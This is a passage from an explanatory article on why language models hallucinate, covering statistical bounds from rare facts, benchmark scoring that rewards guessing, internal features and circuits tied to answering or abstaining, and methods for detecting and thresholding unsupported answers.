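Suppose sr is 20%, each birthday has 364 wrong answers and the model is perfectly calibrated. With 100 million training examples, the corrections come to about 2 percentage points, so the error rate must be at least 18%. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues' figure of "at least 20%" is therefore the limit for very large datasets. They also describe a calibrated procedure with an error rate close to this limit, about 20%. It memorises every birthday in the training text and picks dates at random for everyone else.

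Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not stop models from inventing facts. If the text gives a date for 70% of such people and lists it as unknown for the other 30%, a calibrated model will invent a date for 70% of the people it has never encountered and abstain for the rest.

The bound is uninformative for facts that appear often. For example, sr is close to zero for national capitals, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles are harder to explain. Authors, libraries and other writers mention the same publication many times, so sr should be low, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how the model stores what it learned, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

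"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a trigram model, an old kind of model that predicts each word from the two words before it, to show how much a poor design can matter. The model should continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike, and it will be wrong at least half the time however much text it trains on.

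### Testing the link between rare facts and errors

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on an earlier version of this bound. They used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained each model on 10,000 records drawn from a collection in which they controlled how often each record was repeated. As the share of records that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%.

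An error rate of 50% when every record appeared once is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the share of rare records. The errors also have a different cause from an invented birthday. A bigram model splices records that share an item, for instance by starting with one film and ending with the year of another by the same director. The experiment supports the predicted relationship but does not isolate guessing about unseen facts.

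Miao and Kearns then tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces hallucination. They fine-tuned language models on biographies and repeated a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5%. This made the models overconfident about the repeated facts, which drew probability away from invented ones. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, and the result suggests that doing so may increase hallucination.

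### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Hallucination rates have fallen considerably since the early chatbots. Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

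Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out ahead, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The traditional remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining scores 0. For a model whose best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

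p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays only when

p > L / (1 + L) = t

The threshold t is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is zero, which is why ordinary accuracy favours answering everything. Giving t points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive as a penalty. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a guess is worth making only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

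With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −56.2. Both would have scored higher by declining every question.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every purpose. A wrong expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the question includes the scoring rule. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. They also want developers to add such rules to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would do little to offset the many others that reward guessing.

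### The SimpleQA experiment

To compare the incentives, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the average score per question, first without this check and then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
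|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out, but it raised every score when the rule was stated.

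The gain with a stated rule and no penalty came from a different method than the one that lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so the check picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. In these results, subtracting points for errors was also enough to favour the check, even when the model wasn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty had a separate benefit, because the models adjusted to it. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted in the other direction. When the question told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been declining some questions it could answer.

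The models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, with one exception, but they remained overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although it had in effect been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

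The experiment shows which methods a given scoring rule favours. It does not test whether developers choose models by benchmark accuracy, or whether models would hallucinate less if the main benchmarks changed, though both are plausible because developers publish these scores and compete on them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a threshold, and that grading answers as correct, wrong or missing ignores hedged replies such as "I would guess".

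### Features that respond to familiar names

Scoring may explain why developers end up with models that guess, but not what happens inside a model when it answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signs that a model recognises the subject of a question. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into a small number of active features from a large set.

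The researchers asked two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the model's middle layers and did so for all four types of entity. One feature responded to familiar names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another responded to unfamiliar ones such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

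Ferrando and colleagues changed these features to test whether the model's behaviour depended on them. When they increased the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model (2 billion parameters), it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The same change made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Blocking the "unknown" feature greatly reduced its refusals. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers increased the "known" feature.

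The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, before any chat training, yet changing the features altered refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a way of recognizing entities that the base model already had. The features also affect recall. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and some of them retrieve facts about an entity from its name. These heads attended less to unfamiliar names, and increasing the "unknown" feature made them attend less even to familiar ones.

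Increasing the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, so its effect in the Wilson Brown example was larger than usual. The changes were about twice the size of the model's normal activations, and they had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. A model may also recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about the person. For example, its training data may have included many texts about a politician but none that gave the politician's birthday.

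Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that is more directly related to errors. It is active just before the answer begins and separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about missing information, such as a cause that "remains under investigation". The model had answered every question in this test, including many on which the feature signalled uncertainty.

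### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined why a model answers despite such signals. They measured its leaning just before it produces the first word of a reply. At that point the model has a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and the researchers treat all the others as beginning an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

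Δ(x) = highest logit among answering tokens − highest logit among abstaining tokens

If the margin is zero or more, the model is leaning towards an answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote.

The study tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in one dataset have no definite answer, while those in the other two come with text that lacks the necessary information. The margin was usually higher for answerable questions. Its AUROC for distinguishing them from unanswerable ones averaged 0.811 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, with a range of 0.640 to 0.913. Even so, the margin favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for the best model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to 41% for the worst, Gemma 3 4B.

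Each layer of these models contains several attention heads and a sublayer called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Their outputs add up, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. To find which ones matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, and then added pressure to close every gate or to open every gate. They call a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. The two groups together form the circuit, which contains 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components.

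Commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier than the others. In every model, more than twice as many of them as of the others had appeared by 60–70% of the way through the layers, though the totals were nearly even by the end. On unanswerable questions, the margin rose through roughly the first 80% of the layers whether the model eventually answered or abstained. When the model abstained, the margin then dropped sharply. When it answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% and then fell too little for the model to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the later components correct an early leaning towards an answer, but often not strongly enough.

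Amplifying the components supports this account. On the questions used for this test, moderately strengthening the abstention-promoting components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effects. Multiplying the output of these components by 10 or more meant the models almost never declined an answerable question, but amplifying the abstention-promoting components even 1,000 times did not stop the models from answering unanswerable ones.

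Removing the commitment-promoting components should have made models abstain more, but it switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these components carry most of the information about whether a question is answerable. If so, "commitment-promoting" describes only part of what they do, and the contrast between an early push and a late correction is too simple.

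### A failure of knowledge or of control

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control, because the models answered despite internal signs that a question was unanswerable. The signal's AUROC of 0.811 is weak support for that description, because the unanswerable question still had the higher margin in about one in five pairs. A model relying on that signal would make errors at any threshold. The models also declined about a third of the questions they could have answered, so a bias toward answering doesn't fully explain their errors.

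Evidence for a control failure would be stronger if the model contained information that its output didn't use. To look for such information, the researchers trained a small network to predict answerability from the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, so about two fifths of the wrong decisions were avoidable. But the network learned from labelled examples in the same datasets, so it may have picked up artefacts in how people wrote the unanswerable questions. The gain was 6.9 percentage points on two datasets it had not trained on.

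The unused information also helped mainly by reducing needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. If answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, as the published rates imply, the share of unanswerable questions that got a hallucinated answer fell only from about 30% to 25%.

These datasets also differ from the birthday case in that the prompt contains a sign of the problem, such as a missing document or an unsettled question. A question about an unrecorded birthday looks just like one about a recorded birthday, so to tell them apart the model needs some internal record of what it has learned, such as the features that Ferrando and colleagues found.

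The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini suggest that both kinds of failure occur. When Kalai and colleagues told the model that only correct answers would earn credit, its non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, but its correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on roughly one in ten of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had answered. Its abstentions had therefore been well chosen, and one sentence in the prompt nearly eliminated them, so control matters. But more than half of its answers had been wrong even when it was free to abstain. Better control could not have supplied the missing facts, and it could have turned those errors into abstentions only if something inside the model distinguished them from its correct answers.

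## Measuring and detecting unsupported statements

A hallucination rate describes how a model did on a whole set of questions, so a user can't tell from it which answers are wrong. To find individual errors, developers use detectors, programs that give each answer a score that should be higher when the answer is wrong.

### Current hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, publishes current figures for many models in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers 3,000 questions once, without search tools. The questions cover subjects such as law, health and software engineering.

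Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and a second language model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a unattempted questions, the three scores are

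accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score is the scoring rule with a penalty of 1 for each error. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). It answered about 12% of all questions wrong, which is the difference between the two scores. It gave no correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. The published scores are rounded, so the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

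Earlier figures confirm this arithmetic. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% accuracy and a 72.6% hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1 on the older set of questions, which makes 23.8% of the answers wrong and gives a net score of 43.4. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had 65.4% accuracy and a 63.6% hallucination rate, which also gives 43.4, and Artificial Analysis did report the two net scores as level.

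Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it gave at most about four wrong answers per hundred questions. But versions of Fable 5.2 had the three highest net scores, the lowest of which was 64. Carbon therefore scored at most 64, and with so few wrong answers, its accuracy must have been no more than about two thirds. The table assumes an accuracy of 60% for illustration.

| | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
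|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 79% | about 12% | 67 | about 57% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon, if 60% correct** | 60% | 1.6% | 58 | 4% |
| **A model that never answers** | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

On these numbers, Fable 5.2 is a better choice than Carbon when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. Carbon would be the better choice if the penalty were more than about 1.8 times the reward. A model does not need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate, and the small model LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest, at 8%.

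The net score can also be misleading. When Jackson and colleagues published their first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro then took first place despite a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Scores from that period can't be compared directly with current ones because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

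AA-Omniscience counts only false answers, so it treats a lucky guess as knowledge. It also gives the model no documents, so it is a poor guide to how well a model summarises or searches. The FACTS benchmark from Google DeepMind (2025) scores memory, summarising and search separately. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 55% on questions that involve searching but only by 35% on questions that rely on memory.

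### What the detectors need

| Detector | What it needs | Extra work for each answer | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Token probability** | The model's probabilities for each token | Almost none | Confident errors |
| **Agreement or semantic entropy** | Only the model's text | Several more answers and a comparison of them | Errors that the model repeats |
| **Claim checking** | A source to compare with | A search and a judgement for each claim | Errors that the source shares |
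| **Probe** | The model's activations, and labelled answers for training | A few milliseconds | Errors unlike those in its training data |

Token probabilities are the cheapest signal because the model computes them anyway. Their spread is usually expressed as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. But it also rises when those tokens mean the same thing. If a model gives "raise" and "increase" a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69, even though both words mean higher interest rates.

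The full set of probabilities is also often unavailable for commercial models. A developer can run the answer through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead, but Pesaranghader and Li point out that these measure the open model's uncertainty. The developer can also ask the original model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. This needs no special access, but it was a weak signal in the tests described below.

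### Agreement between repeated answers

A model should give the same answer each time if it has learned a fact, whereas invented details tend to vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea to detect unsupported statements by sampling several responses to the same prompt and checking them for inconsistencies. The method needs only the model's text output, so it works without access to the model's internals.

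The check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA in 2026 is a minimal version, with two answers per question. Their scores show how well it works as a detector. Without the check, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and scored 0.05 with a penalty of 1, so it got 44% wrong. With the check, the corresponding scores were 42% and 0.28, so it got 14% wrong. The check therefore withheld 30 of every 44 wrong answers, at the price of 7 of every 49 correct ones. The same calculation for all four models gives these approximate figures:

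| Model | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Remaining answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 68% | 27% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% | 37% |

For three of the models, one extra answer was enough to detect about two thirds of the errors. The last column shows how many errors went undetected because the model gave the same wrong answer twice.

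A user can make the test harder by rewording the question. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model gives a company's profit for the second quarter of 2024 as $3.7 billion, but as $4.1 billion when the question says "reported for the second quarter". At least one answer must be wrong.

### Semantic entropy

With more than two answers, an analyst needs a measure of how much they disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced one, semantic entropy, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to meanings instead of tokens. The analyst samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing and uses each group's share of the answers as its probability. A program can group the answers by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.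 It can also use NLI, putting two answers together if each entails the other.

Suppose a user asks ten times for Velkov's birthplace. Six answers name Omsk, three name Kazan and one names Perm, in various wordings. The semantic entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. For ten samples, entropy is highest when all ten answers differ, at ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

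If the user asks only for the country and all ten answers are "Russia", the entropy is zero, even if Velkov came from Bulgaria and the model relied on the surname every time. Semantic entropy measures whether the model's answers vary, so it cannot detect a consistent error, which a strong association in the training data can produce.

Even an entropy score of zero is only an estimate. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, ten samples will still all agree about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. Pesaranghader and Li warn that too much variety inflates the entropy, while too little can hide real inconsistencies.

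The main drawback is that ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced this computation by training probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations, without the extra samples. The probes can also work before the model has written anything, though less accurately. Because they learn to predict semantic entropy, even a perfect probe would miss errors that the model makes consistently.

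### Checking claims against a source

To catch an error that the model repeats, a detector has to compare the answer with a source outside the model. It usually first splits the answer into claims, each about a single fact. "Velkov, a chemist from Omsk, won the prize twice" contains at least three. The detector then finds a relevant passage for each claim, either in a document that the user supplied or through a search. Finally, a language model or an NLI classifier classifies whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

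Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25%. If the bank's latest data gives 5.00%, the system flags the claim. A model trained before the rate changed might give the old figure every time, so comparing repeated answers would not reveal the error.

The last step has the same form as NLI, with the passage as premise and the claim as hypothesis, so a checker can rely on the same shortcuts, such as word overlap. Similarity scores can also miss errors, because a sentence with the wrong year is still very similar to the correct one.

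*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used two automatic checks to label answers to questions about short passages. The first accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was similar enough to it. In the second, the language model Mistral 7B judged whether the passage fully supported the answer. The two checks disagreed mainly on borderline cases, such as paraphrases and answers that the passage only partly supported. Such claims are common in real documents, so the judge's accuracy on them matters more than on clear cases.

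In its version of Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal tasks, Artificial Analysis now checks every document a model produces against the task's source documents. Work that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

A missing source is harder to interpret than a contradiction. The claim may be invented, or the search may have failed. In a summary, the claim may also be a true addition, like the election year in the Zac Goldsmith example. The developer has to decide beforehand whether to count such additions as errors.

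### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is wrong, from a model's activations. To train one, the developer collects answers from the model, labels each as right or wrong and saves its activations. Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that such classifiers could predict whether a statement was true, both for statements given to the model and for statements it generated.

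Training a probe takes more resources than running it. Salehmohamed and colleagues saved about 25 megabytes of activations for every answer, or roughly 260 gigabytes for their 10,500 training examples. Once trained, a probe took at most 6.7 milliseconds per answer, while Llama 2 7B took about 4.3 seconds to write one. A probe is also limited by the labels it learns from. Here the labels came from the Mistral judge, so a probe that matched them perfectly would repeat the judge's mistakes.

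A probe can also run before the model starts to answer, using only the activations from the question. The developer can then send a question the probe flags to a search engine or a stronger model without first generating an answer that would be discarded. The commit-abstain margin is another signal available at that point.

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) makes two changes to such probes. The first is to sample ten answers to each question and train the probe to predict the share that are wrong, rather than whether the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model's most likely answer is right but has a probability of only 30%, and the other 70% is spread over various wrong answers. A label based on the most likely answer would mark the question as safe, although a randomly sampled answer would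 usually be wrong.

The second change concerns how the probe combines the activations for the question's tokens. Earlier probes gave every token equal weight. The new one learns a vector q and computes

αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

risk = σ(w · Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ + b)

Here hⱼ stands for the activations at token j, and αⱼ is that token's weight. The probe also learns w and b, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The token weights let the probe give more influence to the tokens that matter most, such as an unfamiliar name.

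They tested five open models with up to 9 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Answering a HotpotQA question requires combining several facts. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the models.

| Detector | Uses the answer? | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | No | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Model's stated confidence | No | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
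| Probe with both changes | No | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Token entropy | Yes | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Probe with both changes | Yes | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On Natural Questions, the probe did as well before the model answered as it did afterward. On HotpotQA, it did worse beforehand, probably because some of the uncertainty arises only as the model works through the steps.

Question length plays the same role here as a hypothesis-only classifier in NLI. It cannot show whether a model knows a fact, so a probe should do clearly better. On HotpotQA, however, the early probe for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, had an AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.595 for question length. The averages also favour the probes because each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset.

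### Whether probes work on new languages and topics

A probe may learn signs of error that are specific to its training questions. *CrossHallu*, by Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), tests this in English and Arabic. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, along with an Arabic translation and a separate Arabic dataset, HalluScore. The detector is a small neural network whose inputs describe how a model's activations and attention change from one layer to the next and how probable each token is. GPT-4o labelled the answers.

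The table gives the AUROC averaged over six open models. The detector was trained on the dataset in the row and tested on the dataset in the column.

| | English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English TruthfulQA** | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| **Arabic TruthfulQA** | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| **HalluScore** | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

On average, changing the language hurt detection more than changing the dataset within Arabic, but the effect varied widely between models. For Silma, a model adapted for Arabic, a detector trained on English had an AUROC of 0.43 on the Arabic translation, compared with 0.79 for one trained on Arabic. A score below 0.5 means the detector rated correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones more often than not. Alansari and colleagues write that switching languages consistently made detection worse, but Phi-4-mini is an exception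 when going from English to Arabic. Its English detector scored 0.780 on Arabic, about the same as its Arabic detector's 0.776.

Detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA seemed to do better on HalluScore than detectors trained on HalluScore itself. For Phi-4-mini, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72. Alansari and colleagues suggest that the TruthfulQA answers are cleaner examples to learn from, but the comparison may depend on very few correct answers. Phi-4-mini's HalluScore detector had an F1 score of 0.978, which is what a detector would get by flagging all 206 test answers if 197 were wrong and nine were right. If there were only nine correct answers, chance in how the detectors ranked a few of them could account for much of the difference.

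The tests between languages also had an advantage that a deployed detector might lack. To put English and Arabic features on the same scale, the researchers rescaled each test set using all of its answers. A developer would first need to collect a batch of answers in the new language, though they would not have to label them.

Orgad and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) that error detectors failed to generalise across datasets. A developer should therefore test a probe on labelled answers from the task it will be used for, even if its published AUROC is high.

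### Setting a threshold

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but someone still has to choose the threshold score at which the system flags an answer. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a person reviews every flagged answer, which costs R, and an error that nobody catches costs E. For an answer with probability p of being wrong, review is worthwhile when p × E is greater than R, that is, when

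p > R / E

If reviewing an answer takes 5 minutes and fixing an uncaught error takes an hour, the system should flag every answer for review that has more than an 8.3% chance of being wrong.

This rule works only if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common way of checking. The analyst sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

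ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and n is the total. Suppose 60 answers have an average confidence of 90% and 45 of them (75%) are right, while 40 others have an average confidence of 60% and 24 (60%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Pesaranghader and Li recommend ECE for finding errors that entropy misses because the model is confidently wrong. ECE can show that a model is overconfident in general, but it cannot identify which answers are wrong because it is calculated over a whole set of answers.

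Many detectors produce scores that are not probabilities. In that case, the developer can label a few hundred answers from the intended task, estimate the total harm from the detector's mistakes at each threshold, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The developer should then check that threshold on a second set of labelled answers.

False alarms become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. On SimpleQA, the two-answer check withheld 30 wrong answers from GPT-5 for every 7 correct ones, so 81% of the withheld answers were wrong. Suppose the same check withholds 68% of wrong answers and 14% of correct ones on an easier task, where only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. It would withhold 34 wrong answers and 133 correct ones, so only 20% of the withheld answers would be wrong.

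With the review times above, the check would still be worth using. Reviewing 167 answers takes 835 minutes and prevents 34 errors, which saves 2,040 minutes. If preventing an error saved only 20 minutes, the same reviews would save 680 minutes, less than they take. This calculation doesn't account for reviewers' attention, and reviewers who find nothing wrong in four out of five flagged answers may stop looking carefully.

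### Choosing a detector

The best way to check a summary is to split it into claims and check each one against the source document, since the source is already available. Comparing repeated answers is less useful here because a model may add the same unsupported detail to every version, and two good summaries may differ only because they include different facts.

For short factual questions, the choice of detection method depends on access to the model. A developer who runs an open model and has labelled questions of the same kind can train a probe and use it to send doubtful questions to a search tool before the model answers. Someone who uses a commercial model can ask the question more than once and compare the answers. If an error would be costly, looking up the fact is safer even when all the answers agree.

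A long report contains so many claims that even a reliable model is likely to get something wrong. If each of 50 claims has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A single semantic entropy score for the whole report would not locate the error, and sampling ten answers for each claim would take 500 answers. Checking the claims against sources is usually more practical, starting with names, figures, dates and references. A checker that caught 80% of wrong claims and wrongly flagged 5% of correct ones would flag about three claims per report, and on average fewer than one of those would be wrong. A reviewer could then look at three claims instead of 50, but the checker would still miss one wrong claim in five.

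## Confident errors that come from learned associations

A strong association in the training data can lead a model to give the same false answer every time with high confidence, so detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty miss the error.

### Statements that a model has met before

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, gave an early demonstration using natural language inference (NLI). They started with pairs in which a premise, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", entails a hypothesis, such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, which gave "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is still true, but the new premise does not entail it, because living in Texas does not make someone a politician.

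In a separate prompt, each model judged whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. When a model had judged it true, it was about twice as likely to say, wrongly, that the random premise entailed it (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). LLaMA and PaLM had received no training after pretraining, so this tendency must have come from pretraining. About one in ten of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by chance, but this would explain the difference only if it happened much more often with hypotheses the models judged true.

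The models also seemed to use names to retrieve remembered statements. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference still holds with Helsinki in place of India and Granny Smith apples in place of rice. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the original entailments, but only 66.5% after McKenna and colleagues substituted rarely mentioned names and 55.3% after they substituted common ones.

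A second cue was how common the wording was. Specific verbs tend to be rarer than general ones, and "sprint" entails "run" but not the reverse, so a rare premise paired with a common hypothesis is weak evidence of entailment. When placeholders replaced names, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept that a random premise entailed the hypothesis if the premise had the rarer verb phrase.

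All three models are now old. They illustrate the risk that a chatbot with a company's staff rules in its prompt could report a rule it learned from another company's handbook.

### Common facts that displace rare ones

When someone asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea, it named Kim Jong Un. The model apparently gave more weight to the country than to the word "singer". *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce errors in which a common fact displaces a rarer one with similar wording.

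To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial sentences made of random tokens. The sentences came in pairs of groups. Both groups shared most of their tokens, but each had its own distinguishing tokens and its own ending, and one group had more examples. The relative hallucination rate R is how often the model gives the common ending to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gives that ending to the common prompt, where it is correct. The results fitted the formula

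R = α log(P / P₀)

Here P is the number of common examples for each rare one, and α and P₀ are constants estimated from the data. Each doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The formula cannot hold for every P, because an error rate cannot rise without limit. Zhang and colleagues tested ratios from 2:1 to 100:1.

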